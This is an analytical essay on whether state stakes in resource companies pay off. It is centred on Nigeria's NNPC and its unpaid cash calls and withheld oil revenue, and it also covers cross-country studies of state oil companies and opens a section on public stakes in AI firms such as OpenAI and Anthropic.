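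State ownership does not explain why Chile wanted more lithium. Corfo agreed to the much larger increase of 2018 when the state held no shares in the business, and until 2031 most of the profit on the additional tonnes goes to SQM. Benavente argued that a gap in production would lose public revenue, most of which comes from rent and taxes. As the landlord, Corfo collects a share of sales and so has reason to want high output, and it also negotiates the quota.

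## Nigeria's unpaid cash calls and missing oil revenue

When Chile's treasury took Codelco's profits, the company borrowed to pay for its mines. Nigeria's state oil company, the Nigerian National Petroleum Corporation (NNPC), often did not pay its share of the costs, so its foreign partners had to lend it the money or invest less. NNPC also sold the state's oil and kept much of the proceeds, so outsiders could not work out how much the state's shares had earned.

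### The joint ventures

In the 1970s Nigeria's government took majority stakes in the foreign companies' onshore and shallow-water oil fields, and NNPC now holds those stakes. The 2012 audit by NEITI, Nigeria's branch of the EITI, lists six such joint ventures. NNPC owned 55 percent of the one that Shell ran, while Shell owned 30 percent, Total 10 percent and Eni 5 percent. NNPC owned 60 percent of the other five, whose operators included ExxonMobil and Chevron.

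NNPC and its partners agreed on a budget each year, and the operator then issued cash calls. NNPC was entitled to 55 or 60 percent of the oil and owed the same percentage of the costs, so the stake would be neutral if NNPC paid its share. The table shows estimates of how much it paid, taken from *Inside NNPC Oil Sales*, a report for NRGI (Sayne, Gillies and Katsouris 2015).

| Year | NNPC's share of the budget ($ billion) | NNPC paid ($ billion) | Part of its share that NNPC paid |
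|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 87% |
| 2007 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 77% |
| 2008 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 68% |
| 2009 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 63% |
| 2010 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 60% |
| 2011 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 53% |
| 2012 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 66% |

Over the seven years, NNPC paid about 65 percent of what it owed. At that rate, if a venture plans to spend $100 million and NNPC holds 60 percent, NNPC pays $39 million instead of $60 million. The private partners can put in $61 million instead of $40 million, or cut the plan to $65 million, of which $39 million is 60 percent.

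NNPC's oil sales were worth several times its cash calls, so the country could have paid. But the money goes to the Federation Account, which the federal, state and local governments divide among themselves every month. Spending on a new well leaves them less to divide now, and the oil may arrive under a different government. The federal budget regularly allotted too little for cash calls, and NNPC also used the cash-call money for other things. NEITI found about $4.2 billion of payments between 2009 and 2012 that appeared in no agreed budget, including $600 million for "security" and $647 million for a pipeline. In Norway, the state's share of the costs has its own line in the budget that parliament passes.

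The operators delayed projects and neglected maintenance. In 2012 a government task force reported that output from the ageing onshore wells was falling by 10 to 12 percent a year. NNPC estimated that by 2014 the industry would need $3.7 billion of new drilling a year to keep output level.

### How the oil companies financed NNPC's share

From the late 1980s, operators sometimes paid NNPC's share of the costs and then sold NNPC's oil until they had recovered the money. Later carry agreements worked similarly, and NNPC disliked them because it had no control over the proceeds. Under the "modified carry agreements" that replaced them, NNPC sells the oil itself and repays the company in cash from a dedicated account.

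Under a modified carry agreement, the oil company pays NNPC's share of a project's capital costs and deducts that spending from its own taxable profit. Nigeria's tax on oil profits was 85 percent in the joint ventures, so the company recovers 85 percent of the money through lower taxes. The other 15 percent comes out of NNPC's share of the project's output, along with enough interest to give the company a return of 8 percent a year. PwC's *Tax Appeal Tribunal Supports Tax Deduction for Modified Carry Arrangement Costs* reports that a tribunal sided with the oil company when the tax authority challenged such a deduction. The treasury therefore bore most of NNPC's costs in lost tax revenue.

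Shell's largest agreement of this kind covered Gbaran-Ubie, an oil and gas project in the Niger Delta. Shell agreed to advance up to $1,691 million and had advanced $1,443 million by the end of 2012. By then it had recovered $1,103 million through lower taxes and $142 million from sales of oil and gas, and NNPC still owed $199 million. Shell had also received $87 million in interest. Across eleven such projects, five operators had advanced $7.7 billion and recovered $6.2 billion.

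An 8 percent return is low by the standards of oil exploration, but these projects mostly developed known fields, where the companies ran little risk of finding nothing. The treasury also seems to have gained. On NEITI's figures, the extra oil from one ExxonMobil drilling programme had yielded $4.3 billion in royalties and profit tax by the end of 2012, while the state had given up $2.5 billion in tax to repay ExxonMobil. Nigeria would have done better still by paying its share on time and keeping the interest.

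Bank loans were less favourable. NNPC and ExxonMobil expanded a plant that extracts liquids from natural gas by borrowing against its future sales. The US agency that guaranteed the loan asked for NNPC's share to be 49 percent instead of its usual 60. NNPC's part of the revenue came to $968 million by the end of 2012. Of this, $717 million went to debt payments and $151 million stayed in the project's accounts as security for the lenders. The Federation Account received $101 million.

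By 2014, 35 percent of the joint ventures' oil came from projects financed in one of these ways, up from 28 percent in 2009.

### The 2016 settlement

In 2016 NNPC still owed its five main partners $6.8 billion for costs from 2010 to 2015. Its shortfall for 2010–2012 alone had been $12.3 billion. The debt was presumably smaller because carry agreements and late payments had covered part of the gap and the ventures had spent less than they budgeted.

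The companies agreed to accept $5.1 billion, a quarter less than they were owed. Nigeria would pay only from output above 2.2 million barrels a day, which the junior oil minister, Emmanuel Ibe Kachikwu, gave as current production. If output did not rise, he said, "we will not pay the $5.1 billion" (World Oil's *Nigeria reaches $5.1-billion debt settlement with oil majors* (2016)). The companies' willingness to sign suggests they had little hope of collecting the full debt. Nigeria owed them another $2.6 billion for 2016.

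The government presented the settlement as the end of cash calls. The ventures would instead cover their costs from their sales before the partners divided what was left. The oil ministry expected this to increase investment and revenue, according to SweetCrudeReports.

By August 2020 NNPC had paid $3 billion and still owed $1.7 billion, according to Engineering News' *Nigeria pays oil majors $3bn, moving closer to ending dues*. The Whistler listed payments to four companies that add up to about $4.2 billion, so at least one of the figures is wrong. Nigeria's total output had not stayed above 2.2 million barrels a day, and the threshold probably applied to each venture separately.

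### Production sharing offshore

Nigeria mostly uses production sharing contracts in deep water, and under these NNPC receives no cash calls. The companies pay their royalties and profit tax in oil before they recover their own costs, and NNPC sells that oil for the state. In 2012 NNPC sold 95 million barrels of this oil from seven contracts, worth $10.6 billion. Almost all of it was tax, because the fields in the deepest water owed no royalty.

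The two sides had no cash calls to dispute, but they disagreed about how much of the oil belonged to each. The companies often rejected NNPC's calculation of their tax, and they accused it of taking more oil than the contracts allowed. The records did not help settle these disputes. When NEITI's auditors added up NNPC's own list of royalties for 2012, they got $719 million, but the list gave a total of $1,371 million.

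Chevron and Equinor (formerly Statoil) took the dispute over the Agbami field to a US court, and Shell and ExxonMobil pursued a similar claim. BusinessDay put the four companies' claims at about $8 billion. They agreed to drop the cases in August 2022, after NNPC extended their contracts (National Daily's *NNPC settles multi-billion dollar oil disputes with Shell, 3 others*). Bonga South West, a large project next to Shell's Bonga field, stalled for almost two decades, in significant part over its terms, according to *The Deep Offshore Oil and Gas Projects* (2026), a note by the law firm Templars on the government's tax credits for such projects.

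### Where the oil money went

In 2013 NNPC sold about a million barrels a day for the state, worth some $41 billion. About half went abroad as ordinary exports. Buyers paid into an account in New York, and the money went to the Federation Account after a deduction for cash calls.

The government sold NNPC another 445,000 barrels a day to supply its four refineries. The refineries could process only about 100,000, and NNPC exported the rest or exchanged it for imported fuel. It paid the proceeds into its own accounts, deducted what it considered its costs and passed on the remainder. NNPC kept $1.6 billion, or 27 percent, of the value of this "domestic crude" in 2004 and $7.9 billion, or 43 percent, in 2012. Partly because of such deductions, the finance ministry's forecast of oil revenue for 2011 was 39 percent too high, according to NRGI.

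Some of the costs were real. NNPC had to sell petrol and kerosene below the import price, and it deducted the difference. But the accounting firm KPMG found that between 2007 and 2009 NNPC paid itself about $6.5 billion in subsidies on 15.6 billion litres of fuel that apparently never reached the Nigerian market. From 2011 NNPC also spent $7.52 a barrel shipping crude to its refineries, compared with about 3 cents by pipeline. It blamed theft from the pipelines, but the refineries produced no more than before.

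The law was unclear about what NNPC could keep. Nigeria's constitution requires all government revenue to go to the Federation Account, while the 1977 act that created NNPC lets it maintain a fund for its operations. Money that NNPC withheld was therefore not necessarily stolen, or even withheld illegally.

From 2011, Nigeria exchanged about 210,000 barrels of oil a day for fuel, and the oil exchanged between 2010 and 2014 was worth about $35 billion. Under the simpler type of contract, a trader received crude and delivered fuel of equal value, minus fees. Under the other type, the trader owed the products a refinery would theoretically make from the crude, a quantity that officials found hard to check. Sayne and colleagues estimated that three clauses in one contract of the second type could have cost Nigeria up to $381 million a year if the trader had fully exploited them, but did not show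 that it had. NNPC later replaced the contracts with terms closer to NRGI's recommendations, and officials claimed that this would save $1 billion a year, according to NRGI's *Better Management of Nigerian Oil Sales*.

NNPC also sold more than 90 percent of its oil to trading companies instead of refineries. Some buyers were politically connected shell firms that resold their allocations at a margin of 25 to 40 cents a barrel. Even if every exported barrel had passed through such a firm, the margins would have totaled about $70 million a year, roughly 1 percent of what NNPC kept from domestic crude.

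### The missing $20 billion

In late 2013 the governor of Nigeria's central bank, Lamido Sanusi, accused NNPC of failing to pass on $49.8 billion of oil revenue between January 2012 and July 2013. He later lowered the figure to $20 billion, and a government committee put the gap at $10.8 billion. President Goodluck Jonathan removed Sanusi in February 2014, and a Senate committee dismissed his claims (Brookings 2015). After a public outcry, the government hired PwC to investigate. It received the report in February 2015 but at first released only a summary, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Anatomy of a Nigerian Oil Scandal* (2015).

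PwC found that the state's oil had brought in $69.3 billion over the 19 months and that NNPC had kept $18.5 billion, close to Sanusi's revised figure. But NRGI pointed out that PwC did not call this money missing, because NNPC had given explanations for it. The evidence of a loss is much stronger for some of the sums than for others.

| Amount | What it was | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
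| $18.5 billion | All the revenue NNPC kept | NNPC withheld it; its right to do so was in dispute |
| $8.8 billion | The part of this that NNPC attributed to fuel subsidies | A real cost, probably inflated |
| $2.1 billion | Expenses that NNPC counted twice or could not document | Unsupported claims, which may include theft |
| $1.5 billion | Minimum refund that PwC recommended | A debt to the treasury that NNPC accepted |

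NNPC said the audit had cleared it. It described the $1.5 billion as taxes, royalties and other charges on oil fields it had transferred to a subsidiary, the Nigerian Petroleum Development Company (NPDC), and said nobody had ever disputed the sum (Realnews' *PricewaterhouseCoopers' Audit Report Clears NNPC*). But the audit could not really clear anyone, because PwC gave no formal opinion and obtained no information directly from NPDC. The audit also concluded that NNPC had a "'blank' cheque to spend money without limit or control".

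One of the largest unexplained sums comes from an offshore block that NPDC wholly owned. NNPC sold the block's oil between 2005 and 2014 for an estimated $12.4 billion. Sayne and colleagues found no record that any of this revenue had reached the treasury, although Eni's subsidiary had financed nearly all of the block's costs. NPDC paid some taxes and royalties in cash and may have spent part of the rest on legitimate business, but no published accounts show how it used the money.

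Muhammadu Buhari defeated Jonathan in the 2015 election after promising to fight corruption. But NNPC's share of the revenue that NRGI examined rose from 51 percent in the first half of that year to 64 percent in the second, and it kept $7.6 billion of $13.2 billion over the whole year (NRGI). Oil prices had roughly halved since 2014, and NNPC's costs had not fallen with them.

### The OPL 245 licence

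allAfrica's *Nigeria*, a news report from March 2026, traces the country's most notorious oil case to 1998, when Sani Abacha's military government awarded the licence for the deepwater block OPL 245 to Malabu, a company set up by Abacha's son and the oil minister, Dan Etete. Malabu paid $2 million of the $20 million it owed for the licence. In 2001 President Olusegun Obasanjo's government revoked the award and gave the block to Shell. It later returned the block to Malabu, and Shell claimed more than $2 billion in damages.

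The parties settled in 2011. Shell and Eni paid about $1.3 billion for the block through the Nigerian government, which passed $1.09 billion of it to Malabu, by then under Etete's control. Italian prosecutors alleged that most of the money went to politicians and middlemen as bribes. An Italian court acquitted Shell, Eni and their executives in 2021. In Nigeria, the anti-corruption agency admitted that it lacked evidence against Mohammed Adoke, the attorney general who had negotiated the settlement, and a court dismissed the charges. No court has found that the companies bribed anyone. But a minister had helped award a public asset to a company he had ties to, and that company received over five times as much from its sale as the state did.

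This did not depend on NNPC's shares in oil fields, since an official with discretion over licences could do the same in a country with no state oil company. An open auction would have been the obvious protection. The 2011 terms may also have cost Nigeria future revenue. Campaign groups estimated that it would receive nearly $6 billion less over the life of the field than under the production sharing contract that Shell had signed with NNPC in 2003.

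In March 2026 the government and Eni agreed to split the block into four licences. Eni will operate them with Shell and NNPC as partners, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Eni and Nigeria resolve license dispute, paving way for offshore development* (2026). The presidency did not publish the new terms but called them a significant improvement on those of 2011.

### The gas company that paid dividends

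NNPC's 49 percent share of Nigeria LNG, which liquefies and exports natural gas, has worked much better. Shell, Total and Eni own the other 51 percent. Nigeria LNG pays for its operations and expansions out of its own revenue and loans, so it does not have to wait for money from the federal budget. NNPC received dividends of about $1.5 billion a year in the early 2010s.

NEITI found year after year that NNPC had not transferred its Nigeria LNG dividends to the Federation Account, although the company pays shareholders in a single, visible payment that should be easy to trace. By 2015, NNPC had kept more than $10 billion in dividends since 2006. Buhari's government released part of the money to the 36 states that July, when many of them were close to insolvent. A well-run company can solve the problem of unpaid cash calls, but it cannot control what a shareholder does with its dividend.

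### The 2021 Act and the order of 2026

The Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 turned NNPC into NNPC Limited, a company whose shares two ministries hold for the public. The company is supposed to operate commercially without government money, keep 20 percent of its profits for investment and pay out dividends. The Act also allows joint ventures to become companies that raise their own finance, as Nigeria LNG does.

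The Act replaced an unclear rule on remittances with one that was generous to NNPC. NNPC could keep 30 percent of the state's profit oil and gas from production sharing contracts as a management fee, and another 30 percent went to exploration that NNPC ran in little-explored regions. The Federation Account received the remaining 40 percent. NNPC no longer had to justify these deductions by its costs, and a more efficient company would have received the same amount.

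The end of the petrol subsidy in 2023 should have removed the largest of the old deductions. But the World Bank reported in May 2025 that NNPC had not begun to pass on the savings until January 2025 and was still keeping half of them to settle what it considered old debts.

President Bola Tinubu ordered a review of the deductions in August 2025. In February 2026 he signed an executive order that ended both 30 percent deductions and required the companies to pay the state's oil revenue directly into the Federation Account. This addresses the main weakness Sanusi and PwC had identified, since NNPC cannot withhold revenue it does not receive. The order may not last, because an executive order cannot amend an act of parliament and a later president could withdraw it. A reform taskforce is preparing further changes (Templars (2026)).

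NNPC Limited also remains more than an ordinary company, since it still holds the licence on the state's behalf under the regulator's terms for new deep offshore contracts (NUPRC's *Termsheet for Deep Offshore PSCs* (2026)).

### Whether output rose or fell

The joint ventures' output fell by a quarter, from 1.45 million barrels a day in 2010 to 1.09 million in 2014, although oil sold for more than $100 a barrel for most of that time. Production sharing contracts grew from almost nothing to about a third of Nigeria's output over roughly the two decades in which NNPC's arrears built up. Both arrangements were with the same government, and the contracts differed mainly in who had to pay the costs.

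The comparison overstates the effect of the cash calls, because the offshore fields were also newer and much harder for thieves and armed groups to reach. By one estimate, thieves took 100,000 barrels a day from pipelines in early 2013. Nigeria's crude output fell below 1 million barrels a day in the summer of 2022, when theft and pipeline closures were at their worst, and had recovered to only about 1.5 million by mid-2025. Shell and Eni have since sold their onshore ventures to Nigerian companies, and ExxonMobil has done the same with its shallow-water fields. NNPC delayed ExxonMobil's sale for almost three years by claiming a right to buy the shares itself.

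Nigerian governments always wanted more oil, and for years their official target was 4 million barrels a day. NNPC's majority stakes in the joint ventures gave them a reason to raise output but also made the state responsible for more than half the cost of every new well. The ventures shrank because the state did not pay its part of the costs and could not protect the pipelines. It would probably have received more oil with a smaller stake.

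## What comparisons across many countries show

Nigeria's oil ventures shrank under majority state ownership, while Botswana's half share in its diamond mines paid well for decades. But the two countries also differ in their minerals, civil services and politics, so nobody can tell from their histories how much ownership contributed. Adding Norway and Chile helps little, because four countries are too few to adjust for their other differences. Researchers have therefore compared dozens of countries and companies. Most of this work covers oil companies that a state owns wholly or mostly, so it is more relevant to Nigeria's state oil company, NNPC, than to a state's 10 percent share in a private mine.

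### Where Norway's division of roles worked

Norway divides the running of its oil sector among a ministry, a regulator and a state company, and its success led development agencies to consider recommending this division to other oil producers. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, compared ten countries that run their oil sectors in very different ways and concluded that a country can do well without this division.

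Separating the regulator from the state company worked in countries that had both capable institutions and strong political competition. A regulator needs staff who understand what the company is doing and politicians who will back them when the company resists. Leaders without serious rivals could often use a single body both to run the business and to regulate it, though Thurber and colleagues warned that this might not survive a change in politics. Countries short of skilled officials might do better to keep them in one body until they have more.

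Countries with competitive politics but weak institutions struggled most. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, cites Nigeria as an example. Nobody there can control the whole oil sector, and the state often lacks the capacity to make separate bodies work. The paper recommends that such countries make small, lasting improvements in skills instead of attempting a major redesign.

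These conclusions rest on the researchers' judgement of ten cases and concern how well the oil sector performed, not whether the population benefited. NRGI treated these as separate questions when it rated twelve state oil companies on how far they had achieved their government's technical and economic goals, and on how accountable they were to the public.

| Government's goals achieved | Companies, with their rating for accountability |
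|---|---|
| High | Statoil, Norway (satisfactory); Petrobras, Brazil (satisfactory); Petronas, Malaysia (partial); Sonangol, Angola (partial); Saudi Aramco (weak) |
| Moderate | KazMunaiGas, Kazakhstan (satisfactory); GNPC, Ghana (failing); Petrovietnam (failing) |
| Low | Pemex, Mexico (satisfactory); NNPC, Nigeria (weak); SNH, Cameroon (failing); NIOC, Iran (failing) |

None of the four companies with a failing grade for accountability achieved its government's goals to a high degree. But Saudi Aramco achieved its government's goals to a high degree with weak accountability, and Pemex did badly with a satisfactory rating.

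### Rules and practice in 74 state companies

For NRGI's *2017 Resource Governance Index*, 150 researchers answered 149 questions about how 81 countries govern their oil, gas and mining. The index scores 74 state companies from 0 to 100. Codelco came first with 90, Statoil scored 80 and NNPC scored 44. Only nine companies reached 75, the threshold for "good". The 74 companies averaged 56 for their rules and disclosures, but 22 for how they sell oil, gas and minerals. NNPC kept so much of Nigeria's money at this sales stage.

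State companies tend to score higher in countries where citizens can choose their government and criticise it, according to Brookings' *What makes an accountable state-owned enterprise?*, an article by NRGI staff. Good formal rules are not enough to prevent corruption, as Brazil's Petrobras shows. Investors admired its corporate governance for years while it was helping politicians siphon off billions of dollars, and the index gave it a score of 65 despite the scandal.

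The index also compares countries' laws with what their officials do. The average score is 54 for laws and 45 for practice. The gap is 3 points in countries that control corruption well, and 12 or 13 in the rest. Copying Norway's laws is therefore likely to help least in the countries with the worst corruption.

Good governance does not depend on state ownership of companies either. The index lists no state company for the United Kingdom, the Canadian province of Alberta or the US part of the Gulf of Mexico, which rank third to fifth, behind Norway and Chile.

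### State oil companies compared with private ones

*Does Ownership Matter?* (Wolf 2008) uses an annual ranking of the world's 50 largest oil and gas companies from 1987 to 2006, with 1,001 yearly observations of 87 companies. On simple averages, the fully state-owned companies look better than the private ones on most measures. But the state-owned companies mostly pump oil, while private companies do more refining and selling of fuel, which is usually less profitable. When Wolf used two statistical models to adjust for this mix and for differences such as size and the oil price, most of the results reversed.

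| Fully state-owned companies compared with private ones | Simple average | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Employees for the same assets | 51% more | 23–71% more |
| Output from the same assets | 45% more | 7–18% less |
| Output per employee | 11% more | 17–32% less |
| Profit as a share of sales | 11.2% against 7.8% | 8.8% against 10.8%, or 12.3% against 12.8% |
| Profit as a share of assets | 7.3% against 6.3% | 7.9% against 9.9%, or 9.3% against 11.0% |

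The adjusted figures for employees and output apply to state companies outside OPEC. State companies in OPEC got about 70 percent more output from the same assets than private companies did. The likely reason is geology, since an average well in the Middle East produced almost 4,000 barrels a day, while an average American well produced 14. Wolf had no direct measure of the quality of each company's deposits, so geology may also distort the comparison outside OPEC.

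Following the same company before and after its government sells shares avoids comparing companies with different geology. Wolf found that profitability rose when state ownership fell. In a related study of 60 share sales by 28 state oil companies, profit as a share of sales rose by 3.6 percentage points over the seven years around the first sale, and output rose by 40 percent. Much of the improvement came before the sale, and governments could get most of it by selling only part of a company. This is the best evidence that ownership itself matters, though governments choose which companies to sell, and when. Ten of the 28 companies that changed ownership in Wolf's main sample were also in the former Soviet Union, where much else was changing.

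Lower profit at a state company also costs the public less than it seems, because the company may be paying more tax. Wolf calculates that if costs are 80 percent of sales, a 10-point difference in tax rates would explain a 2-point gap in profit as a share of sales. Between 1997 and 2001, Mexico took 49 percent of Pemex's revenue in tax, so the company would have reported poor profits even if it ran its fields well.

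*Empirical evidence on the operational efficiency of National Oil Companies* (Eller, Hartley and Medlock, 2011) scores companies on how much revenue they earned relative to their number of employees and quantity of reserves. A company that matches the best in the sample scores 1. Wolf reports that in the 2007 version, which covered 80 companies from 2002 to 2004, state companies averaged 0.27 and the five largest private companies 0.73. State companies' scores rose most when the model accounted for government ownership and cheap fuel sold at home, which suggests that government demands caused much of their shortfall. Wolf adds that some of the rise was automatic, because extra variables always raise the scores.

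Hartley and Medlock's *Changes in the Operational Efficiency of National Oil Companies* (2013) repeated the comparison with 61 companies from 2001 to 2009. State companies were still generally less efficient than the others, but they had improved faster, and selling some of their shares helped.

Scores of this kind are biased against companies that extract their oil slowly. If two companies earn the same revenue with the same staff, the one with larger reserves scores lower, even if its government has chosen to leave oil for later.

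### Slower extraction, riskier investment

State companies extract their oil more slowly than private ones. Wolf estimates that a private company with 4.4 billion barrels of reserves would produce 297 million barrels a year, or 6.8 percent of those reserves. A similar but fully state-owned company would produce 218 million (5.0 percent), and one in an OPEC country 158 million (3.6 percent). In 2006 states owned 89 percent of the oil reserves of the 50 largest companies but only 64 percent of the output.

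Part of this gap may not be real, because some states exaggerate their reserves. Kuwait raised its reported reserves by half in 1985 without a matching discovery, apparently because OPEC had decided to base production quotas on reserves. Pemex cut its estimate by almost two thirds between 1997 and 2002, mainly after independent audits. If the state company in the example had about a quarter less oil than it reported, its rate of production would equal the private company's.

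Slow extraction can also be a choice. OPEC governments hold back oil to support the price, and a state can plan for longer than a company that may lose its licence. Victor's *On Measuring the Performance of National Oil Companies (NOCs)* (2007) nevertheless treated slow extraction as poor performance and called some of the state companies' reserves "dead oil". Wolf objects that leaving oil in the ground may be good for a country. The data cannot settle this, since production is low both when a state is saving oil and when it cannot afford to drill.

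*Risky Bet* (Manley and Heller 2021), a report for NRGI, raises the concern that state oil companies may overexpand. It estimates that they could invest about $1.9 trillion over the following ten years. If the world limits warming to about 2°C, demand for oil falls, and its price drops to around $40 a barrel in NRGI's presentation of the results. Projects costing more than $400 billion in total, about a fifth of the investment, would then fail to break even. All the projects would break even if the world misses its climate goals and oil sells for $60 to $70 a barrel.

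The $400 billion is the whole cost of the projects that would fall short. The loss would be smaller, because they would still sell some oil. So far the companies have been winning the bet. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, averaged about $100 a barrel in 2022 and about $80 in the next two years. But a field approved in 2021 may produce for decades, and the public bears the loss if prices fall later. Some state companies have debts equal to 10 or even 20 percent of their country's GDP, according to NRGI, and several have needed bailouts of billions of dollars.

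*Risky Bet* and Wolf's results are compatible, because a state company can produce a small percentage of its reserves each year and still spend heavily on expensive new fields. State companies account for 40 percent of the industry's investment, according to NRGI's *State Companies Are Risking $400 Billion in Oil Projects*, so any estimate of what they are risking will be large. The $400 billion alone does not show that they take this risk more readily than private companies would. Free shares cannot explain the spending either, because these companies invest their own money, which is ultimately the public's.

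### Oil money, democracy and corruption

Corruption is hard to measure, so researchers who use statistics to study oil and accountability more often look at democracy. The usual argument is that an oil-rich government can keep taxes low and buy support, so it has less need to answer to its citizens. Ross (2013) reviewed this research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption.

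In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as geography.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Oil had no clear effect until the 1970s, when governments nationalised foreign oil companies or forced them to accept better terms. Until the late 1960s, foreign companies had kept most of the profit from oil outside the West, leaving little money to corrupt politics there. Most of the two centuries of data were also uninformative, since in 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 of oil per person.

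Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships above and below that threshold became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those with little or no oil did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold to $500 per person, the difference was fivefold. Their main result held whichever year between 1982 and 1990 they chose as the turning point.

They also rejected a simpler argument by Haber and Menaldo, who had observed that most of 53 resource-dependent countries eventually became more democratic. Countries without oil had democratized faster, and the effect of oil is visible only when the two groups are compared.

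*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and found the same relationship in reverse. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

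This research is more about oil income than state shareholdings. In the 1970s, governments that only renegotiated their contracts also received far more money, and countries usually keep their state oil companies as their oil runs out. Andersen and Ross think state companies made matters worse because rulers used them to hand out favours. But their statistics do not distinguish governments that own their oil companies from those that tax private companies just as heavily.

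### Why the effect of ownership is hard to isolate

Comparisons between countries with and without state oil companies can mislead because governments choose whether to own their oil. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, examined 65 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and found that governments were more likely to set up a state oil company when prices were high, when few institutions could restrain the leader, and when other countries had recently nationalised. Each of these conditions can bias a comparison. Prices that are high at nationalisation often fall afterwards, which makes the new state company look bad. If leaders who face few restraints are also more corrupt, state ownership will be associated with corruption even if it doesn't cause it. And because nationalisations come in waves, many happened in the 1970s, so their effects are hard to separate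 from those of that decade's two oil price shocks.

Mahdavi counts a country as having nationalised once it has a state oil company, whatever that company does. Nigeria, where foreign firms ran most of the fields, therefore falls in the same category as Saudi Arabia, whose state company runs its own. Mahdavi's later book, reviewed in the Texas National Security Review, separates states that took over operations from those that owned shares without control. In it, Mahdavi argues that leaders with a weak hold on power are the most likely to nationalise, so an unstable government may be a cause of state ownership rather than a result.

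Wolf notes that where state and private companies compete, the state company often has first claim on the most attractive fields. Rich fields make it look more efficient than it is, while government requirements, such as selling petrol cheaply, make it look less efficient, and the two effects may not cancel out.

Nobody can separate the effect of Norway's state ownership from that of the strong institutions it already had when it found oil. Norway scores 97 in the 2017 index for general institutions, such as the rule of law and the control of corruption, compared with 90 for Chile, 81 for Botswana and 31 for Nigeria. These scores match how the four countries fared at least as well as the size of the state's share does. Comparing each country with itself over time controls only for factors that never change, whereas institutions change slowly, partly in response to oil.

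Countries that own stakes also usually tax. Norway and Botswana take most of their revenue from the same fields and mines in which they hold shares, so a study that attributes that revenue to ownership also attributes the tax receipts to it. Separating the two effects would require comparing countries that own a lot and tax little with countries that tax heavily and own nothing. The second kind exists, but few governments take large stakes and forgo the tax.

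### Agreement and conflict with the records and histories

All three kinds of evidence support the finding that a state gets little from its stake unless somebody outside the state company can hold the company to account. The payment records link NNPC's missing billions to sales that nobody outside the company controlled. Norway's politicians restrained Statoil at a few critical moments. In the comparisons across countries, separate regulators worked only where institutions were strong, and state companies scored better where citizens had a voice.

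Wolf finds state companies less profitable than similar private ones, yet Chile, Botswana and Norway have collected enormous sums from theirs. Both can be true because Wolf compares state companies with what a private company would have earned from the same assets, while treasury receipts include the value of a rich deposit. Wolf estimates that lower profitability costs a typical company in the ranking $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year. A state with a very good deposit can lose that much and still end up with more money than one that taxes private companies lightly, though it might do better still by taxing an efficient private company heavily.

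The governance scores conflict more sharply with the payment records. Debswana scored 29 in the 2017 index, in the "failing" band, well below NNPC's 44. Yet Debswana paid Botswana's government most of its profits for decades, while NNPC held back a large part of what it owed. Companies score higher on the index for publishing their rules and accounts, and Debswana publishes little. Publication helps outsiders notice when money is missing, but here the payment records better show whether the treasury received it.

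The payment records are almost the only evidence on small free shares. Only 67 of Wolf's 1,001 observations are of companies with a minority state holding, and those are large oil companies, not mines in which the state took a 10% share without paying. No multi-country result in this literature confirms or contradicts what Ghana's and Tanzania's receipts show.

The histories are consistent with Wolf's finding that state ownership has not generally sped up extraction, but they also show why an average can mislead. Botswana cut diamond output because buyers had disappeared, and Codelco's output fell because its ore was getting poorer. Nigeria produced far less oil than it wanted to and did not pay its share of the drilling costs. In a statistical model, all three would appear as a state company producing less, although only Botswana chose to.

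## Whether a stake in an AI company would pay

Ghana's free shares in its gold mines paid little for years, then a good deal once gold became expensive. A free share in OpenAI or Anthropic might do as well or better, but it would start without some of Ghana's advantages. Ghana owned its gold before any company dug for it, the deposits cannot move abroad, and gold has a published price.

### Public title to AI

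Supporters of a public stake in AI claim that the public has title to it, much as a state has title to its minerals. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *Sharing the Algorithm*, the 2025 law article behind the Sanders bill, that AI companies built their models from millions of copyrighted works without permission, and from conversations, faces and voices that belong to everyone. Sam Altman has described the models as trained on the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity", according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. US agencies also funded early research on neural networks and the network that became the internet, and some tax scholars think tax breaks have heavily subsidised AI.

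Clearview AI built a facial recognition system from photographs on the internet. In 2025 a US court approved a lawsuit settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23 percent stake in the company.

But that stake went to the people whose pictures Clearview had used, not to a government. Writers, musicians and programmers, or their publishers, own the copyright in much of what the models learned from, and a payment to the Treasury would not settle what a company owes them. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* reports that Anthropic's leaders took seriously an unsigned memo proposing to give data contributors equity in proportion to their contributions. Many of the people receiving that equity would be foreigners.

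Training also leaves the books and pictures intact, whereas mining uses up the deposit. Scientists published most public research for anyone to use, and since 1980 US law has let universities and companies keep the patents on federally funded inventions. Congress could have asked for shares in return but did not. The public's contribution is a good reason to tax AI companies, but without a licence it could withhold, the government would have to be given shares, buy them or take them.

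A donated stake depends on the company's willingness to give it. The blogger Cameron (2026) writes in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that, after the reports that OpenAI had offered 5 percent, The Washington Sun reported that Altman had privately rejected such a plan. Cameron adds that in October Trump told TIME only that he "might" take a stake. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a negotiated deal to bring non-voting shares or a portion of revenue, which this administration or a later one could give up.

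The state would get no windfall from buying shares at the market price, because that price already includes the profits investors expect. On average it would earn what other shareholders earn, for the same risk. It would also have to borrow the money, because the US budget is in deficit, as Zuckerman points out in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026). Taking the shares through a tax would cost the Treasury nothing, if the courts allowed it.

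### The constitutional objection

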